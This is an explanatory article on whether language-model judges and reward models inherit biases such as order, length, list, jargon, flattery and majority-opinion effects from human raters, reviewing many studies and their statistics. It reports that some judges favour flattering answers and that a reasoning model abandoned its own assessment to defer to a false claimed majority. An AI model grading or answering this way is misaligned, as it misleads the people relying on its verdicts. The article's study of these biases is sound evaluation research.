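# Which language-model judge biases are inherited from human raters

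## What it takes to show that a judge's bias came from people

Language models now do much of the grading that people used to do. For example, a company can compare its new chatbot with the old one by asking a third model which of their answers to each question is better. A language model in this role is a *model judge*. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual formats: the judge gives a score (from 1 to 10, say), answers a yes-or-no question about a text, compares two texts (sometimes allowing a tie), or picks from a longer list. Researchers use the verdicts to rank models, and developers use them to train new ones.

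Reordering the answers, adding bullet points or padding a paragraph can change a model judge's verdict, even though none of these should matter. A feature of this kind is a *cue*, and *cue sensitivity* is how much a verdict changes when the cue changes and the rest stays the same. Models probably inherited some of these biases from people, who respond to many of the same cues, wrote most of the text that models learn from and supplied many of the labels. These facts make inheritance plausible but don't prove it for any particular bias. Better labels should fix a bias that came from raters' labels, but choosing raters carefully will do little about one that came from somewhere else.

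### Reward models and the Bradley–Terry formula

A *reward model* is a language model that developers have trained further to give each answer a numerical score. They then use the scores to train other models, such as chatbots, to produce high-scoring answers more often. When the scores are based on human judgements, this process is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It uses *preference data*, which consists of pairs of answers to the same question, with a label showing which answer was preferred.

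The usual link between scores and labels is the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(score A − score B), where sigmoid(u) = 1 / (1 + e^(−u))

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning under the formula. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. Fitting the model to labels is then a classification problem, as *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) explains. For every pair, the training program computes the probability that the formula assigns to the actual winner, takes the negative logarithm, and adjusts the model's weights to minimize the average. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) notes that because only differences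 between scores enter the calculation, adding the same constant to every score would fit the data equally well.

A model judge is an ordinary chat model with a prompt, so it needs no such fitting. But most chat models were trained on preference data, so a judge can still pick up raters' tastes indirectly.

### Three routes from people to a judge

A human bias can reach a judge through its pretraining text, labels from human raters, or another model's output.

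In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word in text written mostly by people, and it acquires leanings along with the grammar. These leanings can outlast later training. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, built reward models from two base models, Google's Gemma 2 and Meta's Llama 3.2, using identical preference data and settings. They had each reward model score every word in its vocabulary as an answer to prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The Llama version ranked words about freedom and achievement higher than the Gemma version did, and ranked words about love and friendship lower. In one run, the gap narrowed over the first few thousand training steps but then persisted. It took roughly 100,000 preference pairs to bring the two close together, and reward models built on a third base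 model, Qwen, remained apart even then.

Both versions were trained on the same labels, so the labels cannot explain the difference. A leaning that comes from pretraining may still be human in origin, because people wrote the text, but it did not come from raters. It also evidently depends on the details of pretraining, since Llama and Gemma were both trained on human writing and ended up with different leanings.

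When most people think of a judge inheriting bias from humans, they think of it happening through preference labels. Raters pick the longer answer slightly more often than its quality warrants, so the reward model gives longer answers higher scores, and a chatbot trained on those scores becomes wordier.

The third route is through other models. A developer who is short of raters can have a strong model choose the winners, write the answers, or both. The resulting "preference data" mixes human and model work, and it takes some work to find out who did the labelling. For example, the Skywork collection underlies many of the better open reward models. *Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) lists human annotators for 13,930 of the collection's 81,973 pairs, or 17%. GPT-4 labelled another 10%, and an existing reward model, ArmoRM, picked the winner in the remaining 73%.

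Even 17% overstates the share of those labels that reflect human preference. In nearly half of the human-annotated pairs, annotators recorded whether a request was harmful and whether the answer refused it. Liu and colleagues then chose the winner by rule, favoring refusal for harmful requests and compliance for harmless ones. In the remaining 7,221 human-annotated pairs, about 9% of the collection, the winner is the answer that people rated as more helpful.

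Model-generated data can also contain cues that no person would respond to. *RM-R1* (2025) reports that in one part of the Skywork collection, roughly 30% of the total, every rejected answer contained a stray formatting marker of the kind that opens a chat turn, while none of the accepted answers did. A reward model could get all of those pairs right just by detecting the marker.

### What a comparison can find

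The basic experiment shows the same items to people and to a model. The cleanest items are *counterfactual pairs*, two versions of one answer that differ, as far as possible, only in the cue. The rate at which people pick the version with the cue, compared with the 50% that indifference would produce, is the *human baseline*. Five outcomes are possible, here with invented numbers:

| Finding | People pick the cue | Model picks the cue |
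|---|---|---|
| Same size | 60% | 60% |
| Amplified | 60% | 85% |
| Only in models | 50% | 70% |
| Only in people | 60% | 50% |
| Opposite direction | 60% | 35% |

Each cue and each judge needs its own comparison. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found length bias in three of four judges but not in the fourth, a Skywork model, and warns that a judge's overall rate of agreement with people can hide such differences. Two judges may agree with people equally often but go wrong on quite different answers.

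Finding a bias of the same size in people and a model does not prove that the model inherited it. Suppose that both pick whichever answer comes first 55% of the time. People might do so because their attention flags, and the model because of the way it processes long inputs, so the rates would match even though the causes were unrelated. The cue might also have some real merit. If a list is easier to read than a paragraph, people and models could come to prefer lists independently. Nor does a match show how the model acquired the bias, since pretraining text, raters' labels and another model's labels could all produce it.

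A bias that appears only in models can still come from human data, even if the raters didn't have it. Suppose the longer answers in the training data were mostly better, and raters chose them for that reason. The labels would then favor longer answers even though no rater cared about length, and a reward model trained on them could learn a length bias that people don't show on carefully matched pairs.

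### Three tests for inheritance

To get from a match to an inherited bias, a researcher needs evidence about the training itself.

One piece of evidence is that the cue predicts the labels in the training data. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 training examples from the Skywork collection. In pairs where only one answer used list formatting, that answer was preferred 65.5% of the time. For technical jargon, the figure was 54.4%. A reward model can learn from this imbalance. The paper describes these preferences as human choices, but given who labelled the collection, most were probably made by ArmoRM or GPT-4. The figures therefore don't establish that the bias towards lists came from people.

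It also matters whether the bias was absent, or at least weaker, before the model saw the labels. This is awkward to check because a base model has no reward score to inspect. Christian and colleagues instead measured the probability each base model assigned to the various words as answers. The split between freedom and love already appeared in both the pretrained models and the versions that developers had tuned to follow instructions, so that leaning did not originate in the preference labels. Few studies of judge bias include such a before-and-after comparison.

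The most direct test is to change the labels and see whether the bias changes too. Bharadwaj and colleagues added training pairs in which GPT-4o had rewritten the losing answer to contain the cue, and after retraining, the reward models chose jargon-heavy and vague answers much less often. This shows that labels can change the bias, but it is weaker evidence about where the bias came from, because enough corrective examples might remove a bias of any origin. A more informative experiment would train the same base model twice, once on the original labels and once on a copy in which the cue wins exactly half the time. If the bias appears only after training on the original labels, those labels caused it.

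Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) came closer to such a design in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, using a method they call cross-tuning. They took two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, and the two instruction datasets that had been used to tune them, and trained each model on each dataset with three random seeds per combination. They then measured 32 cognitive biases, such as anchoring (a number in the question pulls the answer towards it), by comparing a neutral prompt with one that contained the trigger. Models with the same pretraining resembled each other more than models with the same tuning data, the opposite of what we would expect if the tuning data caused the biases. On a measure of clustering that runs from −1 to 1, grouping by pretraining scored 0.104, grouping by tuning data 0.028, and random grouping 0.014.

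Those scores are all low, so the clusters are loose. The models were also tuned on example answers rather than preference labels, and tested on decision tasks rather than grading texts. The result therefore does not carry over directly to a judge's preference for long answers, but repeating the experiment with preference data could settle several disputes about judges.

### How a 60% preference becomes a 100% preference

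Amplification sounds as if something must have gone wrong in training. Nothing need have. Take pairs of answers that are equal in every respect except length, and suppose that raters choose the longer one 60% of the time. Let d be the score of the longer answer minus the score of the shorter one. The average training loss is

−[0.6 × ln sigmoid(d) + 0.4 × ln sigmoid(−d)]

and it is smallest where sigmoid(d) = 0.6, that is, where d = ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. A reward model with this gap reproduces the raters perfectly. It has their bias at exactly their strength. Now ask it which answer is better, and take the one with the higher score. The longer answer has the higher score in every pair, so it wins 100% of the time.

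A chatbot that simply maximises the reward will always give the majority's answer, even if the majority is only 51%, as Xiao and colleagues point out. In practice developers keep the chatbot near its starting point during training, so the effect is a matter of degree. In the idealised version that Shapira and colleagues analyse, training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(β × score), where β is the strength of the training. If the chatbot began by writing long and short answers equally often, and long answers score 0.41 higher, it will write 60% long answers at β = 1, 88% at β = 5 and 98% at β = 10. Picking the best of several drafts has a similar effect. With four drafts, each equally likely to be long or short, a long one gets the highest score 94% of the time. Shapira and colleagues conclude that optimising for the score in these ways amplifies an existing tilt in the scores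 but does not create one.

A majority vote among people also amplifies a preference, but more gradually. If three independent raters each choose the longer answer with probability 0.6, the majority chooses it with probability 0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.648. That probability rises to about 0.68 with five raters and 0.98 with 101. Always choosing the answer a reward model scores higher is like taking the vote of an infinitely large panel.

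How often human raters choose something is not on the same scale as how often it is chosen by a model that always gives its likelier verdict, so a gap between the two is weak evidence that the model's preference is stronger. In *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026), two people compared 30 pairs of answers, each with the same content in markdown (the simple markup behind headings, bold type and bullet points) and in plain prose. They preferred markdown 57% of the time on average. Four of five model judges preferred it between 73% and 97% of the time on the same pairs, and Soumik reads the difference as bias. That may well be correct, but a judge with the same 57% preference for markdown in every pair would choose it all 30 times if it always gave its likelier verdict. The human figure also comes from only 60 verdicts, so its margin of error is at least 12 points either way.

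The qualification "equally strong in every pair" matters because an average of 60% could also arise if every rater prefers the longer answer in the same 60% of pairs and the shorter one in the rest. A perfect copy of those raters would pick the longer answer 60% of the time, so a judge that picked it 100% of the time would depart from their preferences. Distinguishing these cases requires several verdicts per pair, and many studies collect only one or two.

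For a reward model, researchers can simply put the score gap through the sigmoid and compare the resulting probability with the human percentage. For a model judge, they can read off the probability that the model assigns to each verdict, or ask it many times and count the verdicts. Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, start from such probabilities in a regression that links human and model scores. These figures still need to be checked against people. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) compared the spread of judges' verdicts with the spread of human verdicts on 961 items from MT-Bench, a standard set of chatbot answers, and found at best a weak correlation, so if a judge assigns 60% to an answer, the share of people who would choose it may not be 60%.

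### Whose baseline, and a baseline for what

The human preferences that a judge is compared with depend on how the study measures them. For four of their five cues, Bharadwaj and colleagues recruited raters through Prolific, a website that supplies paid participants. The raters were fluent English speakers in the United States and Britain who had near-perfect approval records and had passed a screening test for AI tasks. Three of them judged each pair, and the majority decided. This procedure is careful by the standards of the field, but it gives a baseline for only one population, and doctors reading medical jargon might well have different preferences. With 100 pairs per cue, the baseline also has a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way. Taking the majority of three raters further shifts the baseline by turning a 60% preference into one of about 65%.

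The question put to raters matters as much as who they are. A rater who likes the warmer of two answers but knows it is wrong can honestly choose it when asked which they prefer, but would be mistaken to choose it when asked which is correct. Vaguer instructions leave raters to decide for themselves what to judge. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, point out that "helpful" can mean informative to one person, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third, so raters who seem to disagree about an answer may be judging different things.

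Ghafouri and colleagues doubt that raters always have a preference to measure. Decades of survey research show that people answer questions on which they have no opinion, and often form a preference on the spot from whatever is salient. When Ghafouri's team removed the least consistent raters from existing datasets, the majority verdict on whether content was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. The team accepts that people have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better. Counterfactual pairs are close to the opposite case, because the experimenter has made the two answers as equal as possible. A human rate near 50% may mean that people are indifferent to the cue, are guessing, or are evenly split between liking and disliking it.

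In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) draw a more radical conclusion from similar evidence. They propose assessing judges without human labels, by checking whether a judge's verdicts are consistent with one another. They cite agreement rates between human raters of 66% and 63% on two well-known datasets, and in their own test on difficult comparisons, people's verdicts were inconsistent in about a third of pairs when the order of the answers changed. Their method avoids the noise in human data, but it cannot show whether a judge's bias came from people. A judge that always picks the longer answer is perfectly consistent, whether or not people share that habit.

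Whether a judge counts as biased depends on the standard it is compared with. Soumik uses an absolute standard. The two versions have the same content, so the right verdict is a tie and any lean towards markdown is bias. By that standard the two human raters were biased too. Bharadwaj and colleagues use people as the standard, measuring how often a model picks the cue (skew) and how often it contradicts the human majority (miscalibration). A judge that picked markdown 57% of the time would be biased by the absolute standard but not by the human one. Maia Polo and colleagues argue that if the aim is to predict human verdicts, a judge should be corrected relative to people, because removing its response to something people also value would widen the gap between them. They add that a gap can be neutral or even favour the model.

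On a factual question, a judge's agreement with human raters can differ widely from its accuracy. Suppose two-thirds of raters choose an answer that repeats a popular misconception. A judge that always picks the correct answer makes no errors but is far from the human baseline, while one that reproduces the raters' percentages matches the baseline exactly and is wrong two times in three. The judge that matches the raters is better for predicting which answer users will like. It would be dangerous for grading medical advice, and no comparison with the raters would reveal the problem, because they make the same errors.

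## Answer order, majority opinion and irrelevant details

Koo, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators*, ran an early test of the same biases in people and in model judges. Nobody would choose the models in their benchmark, CoBBLEr, as judges today, but its human study is still worth reading closely because few later papers have one.

Sixteen models, from GPT-4 down to small open ones, judged answers to 50 questions, such as whether Queen Elizabeth I read the works of Jean-Paul Sartre. Each judge saw a reference answer and two anonymous answers, labelled System Star and System Square, and chose the more coherent one. Every comparison ran in both orders. To test the influence of majority opinion, the researchers added a made-up statistic, "85% of people believe that System Star is better." To test distraction, they added an irrelevant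 detail, such as that System Star likes to eat oranges and apples.

For the human study they hired 75 workers per bias on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each worker judged 30 pairs. Half of these were repeats of the other half, with the order reversed or the added sentence moved to the other answer. That makes 750 pairs per bias, each judged by three people. The paper sets people beside a single model, Vicuna, a 13-billion-parameter open chatbot. Here are two more of its judges, and the scores for choosing at random:

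| | Order | Length | Majority | Distraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.20 | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.35 |
| GPT-4 | 0.17 | 0.56 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| ChatGPT | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.86 | 0.06 |
| Vicuna | 0.32 | 0.53 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Random choice | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The length column is the share of verdicts for the longer answer, so 0.5 is neutral.

### What a score of 0.47 means

The human score of 0.47 suggests that the statistic swayed people, even though someone who ignored it would agree with it in about half of single comparisons. The score seems to measure agreement across two comparisons. According to the appendix, people saw both versions of each pair, and the researchers divided the number of biased pairs by 15, the number of distinct pairs. They don't define a biased pair, but it is probably one where the rater sided with the statistic both times, even though it had moved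 to the other answer. A rater choosing at random would do that a quarter of the time, which matches the random score of 0.25. This reading also fits GPT-4's score of zero, which would otherwise mean that GPT-4 went against the majority every time.

On this reading, a rater with a steady opinion who ignored the statistic would score 0, so 0.47 is a large effect. If the raters held steady opinions on the remaining 53% of pairs, they agreed with the statistic in about 74% of their verdicts. Following it was somewhat reasonable, because the opinion of 85% of people is evidence when two answers are hard to choose between, and the raters couldn't have known it was invented.

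The human scores for order and distraction are harder to interpret. Workers who clicked at random would score 0.25 on both, and people scored 0.20 for order and 0.35 for distraction. Some of that is presumably carelessness, since workers earned $2.50 for 30 comparisons. Separating carelessness from bias requires knowing how often people went against the cue both times, because biased raters do so less often than they follow it, while careless raters do both equally often. The paper reports both figures for the models' order scores (GPT-4 chose the first answer twice in 17% of pairs and the second answer twice in 6%), but only the larger one for people.

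### Were models more biased than people?

Koo and colleagues conclude that most models are more biased than people. Their results support this for the majority statistic, on which 11 of the 16 models scored above the human score of 0.47. Five models scored lower, but three of them often failed to produce a usable verdict. The other two were GPT-4 and Falcon.

Nine of the 16 models were less distracted by irrelevant details than people were, and the average score over all 16 was about 0.33, slightly under the human 0.35. The published comparison used Vicuna, the third most distractible model in the set, so it makes the gap between models and people look much more general than it was.

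There is also reason to doubt that the human raters' 0.47 and Vicuna's 0.81 measure the same bias. In a follow-up, the researchers changed the statistic so that 0% of people preferred the named system. ChatGPT's score fell from 0.86 to 0, as it should if the model had been deferring to the majority, but Vicuna's only fell from 0.81 to 0.79. Vicuna apparently chose whichever system the extra sentence mentioned, which would explain why a remark about fruit worked nearly as well. The researchers did not test the 0% version on people, but probably few would have picked an answer because nobody preferred it.

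### When the answers change places

Position bias is the tendency to choose an answer because of where it stands. Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL*, add it to the Bradley–Terry formula as one extra number per judge, b:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(score A − score B + b) when A comes first, and sigmoid(score A − score B − b) when A comes second

A positive b favours the first answer and a negative b the second. When b = 0.5 and A is three points better than B, A wins 97% of the time in first place and 92% in second, so the order hardly matters. If A is only 0.2 points better, it wins 67% of the time in first place and 43% in second, so the order changes which answer is more likely to win. The same judge can therefore look very biased or barely biased depending on how close in quality the paired answers are.

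*Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) found this pattern. Swapping the answers changed 46.3% of GPT-4's verdicts when the two chatbots being compared were close in quality, and 5.0% when one was clearly better. For ChatGPT, the figures were 82.5% and 52.5%. The prompt instructed both judges not to let the order affect them. GPT-4 tended to favour the first answer, and ChatGPT the second.

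The best comparison with people on the same items comes from *PARIKSHA* (Watts, Gumma and colleagues, 2024), in which GPT-4 and native speakers of ten Indian languages compared the answers of 30 models. *PARIKSHA* repeated 10% of the pairs with the answers swapped, and both GPT-4 and the people kept their verdict more than 90% of the time. But this was an easy test. Each human verdict was the majority vote of three people, which reduces the effect of individual lapses. The models also ranged from very good to nearly unusable in these languages, so many pairs can't have been close.

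The raters and GPT-4 differed more in their use of ties, which both could declare. When people had marked both answers as containing made-up content, GPT-4 still picked a winner in 87% of cases, compared with 53% for people. Watts and colleagues take this as a sign that the model is more decisive. GPT-4 may also have called fewer ties because it missed the fabrications. It was worse than people at detecting them when it scored answers one at a time. A judge that avoids ties must choose between near-equal answers, and order matters most for those pairs.

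Both people and models are much less consistent on difficult pairs. In the test by Feng and colleagues, people changed about a third of their verdicts. In a separate sample of 1,120 pairs from the same project, the rate was 25.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 44.4% for Qwen3-4B and 76.2% for Llama 3 8B. The samples differ, so the comparison is rough, but people seem to fall within the models' range.

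### Position bias in newer judges

Measurements from 2026 differ in the size of the bias and even in its direction. *BayesJudge* (2026) had three models compare summaries of news articles. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave 908 verdicts that depended on the order, of which 794 favoured the second summary both times and one favoured the first both times. GPT-4o-mini also favoured the second summary, but less strongly, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash showed almost no preference for either position. Yet in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini favoured the *first* answer on 21 of 29 questions. The sample is small, but it suggests that the direction can depend on the task or the prompt as well as on the model.

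When a judge grades a single text, the order in which its instructions list the possible grades can also bias it. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, shuffled that list so that an unbiased judge would pick each of the five positions 20% of the time. On one set of summaries, Google's Gemma-3-27B picked the last position 31.4% of the time and the first 11.5%. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B favoured the first position, while the larger GPT-OSS-120B picked all five about equally often.

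The strongest current models are less sensitive to answer order, at least on text. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) found that five judges released in 2026, among them GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, hardly ever changed their verdict when the answers were swapped. Each pair had a known better answer, so the judges might change their verdict more often on closer pairs. Order still affected verdicts on video. In *MEDit-Bench* (2026), Gemini 3.5 Flash compared video edits made by people with edits made by AI, and preferred the human edit 55.6% of the time when it came first but only 20.2% when it came second. Repeated runs in the same order gave nearly the same results, so noise doesn't explain the difference.

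### Majority claims in newer judges

Lukassen and colleagues also repeated the majority test, with sentences claiming that between 60% and 90% of people preferred the worse answer. They counted how many verdicts changed and subtracted the number that change anyway when a judge gets the same prompt twice. They counted the remainder as a bias only if it exceeded 5 in 100 even at the low end of its margin of error. Besides ordinary judges, they tested eight typed decision models, which are mostly language models retrained to output a probability for each option instead of text. Several of these favored the answer that most people supposedly preferred. Across all the bias tests, the typed decision models were more biased than the ordinary judges of 2026.

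Reasoning before the verdict does not reliably protect a judge from majority opinion. *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1, which writes out a long chain of reasoning before answering, lost much of its accuracy when a false majority backed the wrong answer. The written reasoning often began with an independent assessment, then turned to the claimed consensus and revised the criteria until the two agreed. The paper compares this to the way people give in to social pressure. The similarity is real, but it is weak evidence of the cause. A model could learn to defer to majorities from any large body of text in which most people are usually right. It is less likely to have learned this from raters' labels, because preference data seldom includes what everyone else chose.

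### Can raters' labels teach a position bias?

Human raters may have a slight position bias of their own. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) describes data collected to train reward models, in which people preferred the second answer in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%, and were undecided in the rest. The researchers suggest that the later answer may leave a stronger impression, or that better models may have written more of the second answers. Votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare two anonymous chatbots, show no clear preference for either position. In the sample that Cai and colleagues used, the first answer won 2,771 times and the second 2,659 times, a gap small enough to be due to chance.

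But if raters do lean towards the second answer and the order is random, what a model can learn from their labels depends on whether its input shows the order.

An ordinary reward model doesn't inherit raters' preference for the first or second answer, because it scores one answer at a time. The preference only makes its scores less accurate. Suppose one answer is a full point better than another and should win 73% of the time, but the raters lean strongly toward the second answer (b = −1). They will choose the better answer 88% of the time when it comes second and 50% when it comes first, or 69% on average. A reward model fitted to these labels will learn a gap of 0.8 instead of 1, so it will slightly underrate the better answer but favor neither position. A chatbot trained on those scores can't learn the lean from them either, unless the task being scored was itself a comparison.

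A judge trained to read both answers together and predict the label can learn the raters' position bias. Randomizing the order makes good answers equally common in both positions, but it doesn't remove the bias from the labels. If raters pick the second of two equally good answers 53% of the time, the judge can learn to do the same, and if it always gives its likelier verdict, it will pick the second every time. Training on each pair twice, with the answers and the label swapped in the second copy, fixes this because each position then wins exactly half the time. The HelpSteer2 team did this for one of its judges.

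When a model supplies the labels, its position bias can be much larger than any seen in people. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), the smallest version of Google's PaLM 2 chose the same position in both orders for 56% of pairs and the largest for 18%, nearly always the first position.

Raters' labels could teach some judges a position bias, but they don't explain the measured biases well. Most of the judges studied are general chatbots, which learn from raters mainly through scores for single answers. These judges also favor different positions, whereas a habit common to human raters should push them all the same way. Lukassen and colleagues' tests of typed decision models suggest a cause closer to the judge itself. All eight models changed verdicts when the answers swapped places. One of them, Perplexity Decider, was retrained from Qwen3.8-27B, which is also one of the five ordinary judges whose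 verdicts hardly changed. The two share their pretraining, so the difference must come from the retraining or from the short explanation that the ordinary judge writes before its verdict.

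## Length, lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness in controlled pairs

A reward model can detect an answer's length, layout and way of addressing the user but not its position, so inheritance is more plausible for those cues than for answer order. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested five of them: length, list structure, technical jargon, flattery and vagueness. They showed people and models the same altered answers, looked for the cues in the training data of some of the models, and then changed that data to test the effect.

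### Rewriting each answer twice

Changing only one thing about an answer is hard. Comparing existing answers with and without a cue doesn't isolate the cue's effect, because the two groups also differ in other ways. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a collection in which the most negative texts also contain the most typos. A reward model that penalized only typos would appear to penalize negativity.

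It is better to have a language model rewrite each answer with instructions to alter only the cue, but the model also makes other edits to clean up the text. Reber and colleagues had a model reverse the sentiment of a set of answers and then reverse it back. The answers' scores did not return to their original values, as they should have if only the sentiment had changed.

Their solution is to compare the first rewrite with the second and ignore the original. Suppose that a reward model gives 0.3 points for jargon and 0.5 points for fixing typos (the numbers are invented):

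| Version | Jargon | Typos | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | No | Yes | 2.0 |
| First rewrite, to add jargon | Yes | No | 2.8 |
| Second rewrite, to remove jargon | No | No | 2.5 |

The original and the first rewrite differ by 0.8, which overstates the effect of jargon because the rewrite also fixed typos. The two rewrites differ by 0.3, which is the correct estimate because both have had their typos fixed.

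Reber and colleagues prove that this method gives the right average under two conditions. The side changes must not depend on whether the rewriter adds or removes the cue, and they must change the score by the same amount whether or not the cue is present.

Bharadwaj and colleagues used the method for all five cues, with GPT-4o writing the original answers and both rewrites. The conditions are doubtful for some of the cues, especially vagueness. To make an answer vague, GPT-4o had to touch on many aspects of the topic without giving much detail. To make it specific again, it had to pick the most relevant aspect and go into more depth, keeping the length about the same. The specific version therefore contains information that the vague one lacks. One question asked how researchers had studied the generation of clarifying questions. The specific answer discussed the shift to models such as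 BERT and GPT, while the vague one went through headings like "Data Utilization" and "Diverse Applications". Most of the human raters preferred the specific answer, with good reason. A model that prefers the vague one is misjudging quality, which is a more serious mistake than being swayed by an irrelevant cue.

The published prompt for removing list structure is word for word the same as the prompt for removing flattery. This is probably a copying error in the appendix, since the results for lists look nothing like those for flattery.

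### Who judged the pairs

Three people judged each of the 100 pairs per cue. They could declare a tie and had to explain their choice. Prolific participants judged the pairs for four of the cues, but the vagueness questions often required specialist knowledge, so three of the paper's authors judged those pairs. They knew what the study was about, and an answer full of sweeping generalities is easy to recognize. The human baseline for vagueness is therefore much less independent than the other four.

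The Prolific raters and the model judges also got slightly different instructions. The raters were told to pay close attention to "the content and formatting of the responses", while the judges' prompt asked only which response was better. Mentioning formatting may have made the raters more sensitive to lists.

Seven models judged the same pairs. Three were model judges (GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro), which newer models have since replaced. The other four were reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, built on Google's Gemma 2 and Meta's Llama 3. All four were trained on the Skywork collection, so a quirk in that data could affect them all.

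### Skew and miscalibration

Bharadwaj and colleagues report two numbers for each model and cue:

skew = pairs in which the model chose the altered answer / all pairs

miscalibration = pairs in which the model's choice differed from the human majority's / all pairs

The "altered answer" is the longer, more list-like, more technical, more flattering or vaguer one. The human baseline is the same skew calculated from the raters' majority verdicts. Excluding pairs in which the three raters reached no majority for either answer leaves 85 to 98 pairs per cue.

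Miscalibration is at least as large as the gap between the human and model skews, and it can be much larger. Suppose people chose the longer answer in the first 50 of 100 pairs, and a model chose it in the other 50. Both would have a skew of 50%, but they would disagree about every pair. A matching skew means only that people and the model choose the answer with the cue equally often.

### What people and reward models preferred

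The reward models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases, averaged over the five cues. The average hides large differences between them:

| Cue | People chose it | Reward models chose it | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 34% | 60% | Below 44% |
| Lists | Well over half | About as often as people | 13% |
| Jargon | 21% | 48% | Over 50% |
| Flattery | About 50% | Near or below the human rate | 41% |
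| Vagueness | Roughly 20% | 61% | Over 50% |

The upper limit for length and the human figure for vagueness are estimates. The limit for length is what remains after subtracting the other four cues from the total implied by the average. The figure for vagueness comes from a similar calculation. The reward models' skew differed from the human skew by an average of 20.5 points, or 102.5 points across the five cues. Length and jargon account for 53 of these points and lists for almost none, so the remaining 49.5 must come from vagueness and flattery. If flattery accounts for 10, people chose the vague answer about 21% of the time.

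People preferred the shorter answer in 59 of 89 pairs, while the reward models chose the longer one 60% of the time. GPT-4o had lengthened the longer answers while trying to change nothing else, so the added text was mostly padding. Researchers often blame raters for wordy chatbots, and they could still be right, because people who dislike padding may like long answers that contain more information.

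People rejected jargon in 72 of 91 pairs, but the reward models were nearly indifferent to it, with a skew of 48%. They disagreed with people more than 50% of the time. A coin flip would disagree half the time, and always choosing the plainer answer would disagree only 21% of the time. The human preference comes from a particular group, since Prolific raters are mostly not specialists in the subject of the question, and the rewriting prompt aimed the jargon at "a technically proficient audience".

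Lists are the only cue on which people and models clearly agree. Both chose the more structured answer most of the time, and they usually chose it in the same pairs. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) also report in *From Lists to Emojis* that human evaluators, GPT-4 and leading reward models all favor lists.

### Judges and reward models differ on flattery

People chose the more flattering answer about half the time. The reward models chose it about as often or slightly less, but the three model judges chose it about 75% to 85% of the time. The flattery was mild, since GPT-4o was prompted to validate the user's perspective and mirror their language without overdoing it.

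Here the judges show a bias toward flattery that the reward models don't. This may suggest that raters' labels aren't its main source, since we might expect the bias to be clearest in reward models, which are trained directly on preference labels. But the comparison is inconclusive because the judges were trained on other preference data, which their developers have not published. Other researchers have looked more directly for a preference for flattery in human preference data.

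Some reward models are susceptible to flattery. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues measured biases in five high-quality reward models, including the state of the art, and found continuing problems with sycophancy, length and overconfidence. Bharadwaj and colleagues may have got a different result because the flattery in their pairs was mild, or because of the particular labels used to train their four reward models.

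### How much the human majority can tell us

The disagreement of 41% on flattery looks bad for the reward models, given that their skew was close to the human one. But it may say more about the raters. Bharadwaj and colleagues report an agreement score for each cue, which counts a pair as 1 if all three raters agreed and as 2/3 if they split two to one. Three people flipping coins would all agree a quarter of the time, so they would score 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 2/3 = 75%. The actual scores can be turned back into the share of unanimous pairs:

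| Cue | Agreement score | Unanimous pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 71.9% | 16% |
| Flattery | 74.1% | 22% |
| Jargon | 77.3% | 32% |
| Lists | 80.7% | 42% |
| Vagueness | 85.7% | 57% |
| Coin flips | 75% | 25% |

For length and flattery, the raters agreed with one another no more than coin flips would. Ties lower the agreement scores a little, but not enough to change this conclusion. People did have a preference about length, since they chose the longer answer in only 30 of 89 pairs, which is too lopsided to be chance. But there is little sign that they agreed on which pairs were the exceptions.

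If every rater has a 39% chance of choosing the longer answer in any pair, the majority of three will choose it about 34% of the time, as happened here. The most accurate model of such raters would always choose the shorter answer, and it would still disagree with the majority in 34% of pairs. For flattery, where people were evenly divided, even a perfect model would disagree about half the time. The measured disagreement of 41%, from 85 pairs, is within the margin of error of 50%, so it is not evidence that the reward models predicted people's preferences badly.

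The raters may not have been guessing. *Diverging Preferences* (2025) sorted the reasons for disagreement in human-labeled preference datasets into ten categories and found that most disagreements come from factors such as response style and underspecified tasks rather than simple noise. Perhaps some people like having their perspective validated and others find it grating. The majority then depends on which three people happened to get the pair, which limits what a model can achieve just as much as guessing would.

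The human figures for lists and jargon are more reliable because the preferences are stronger. Raters agreed most on vagueness, but the three who rated it were also the researchers.

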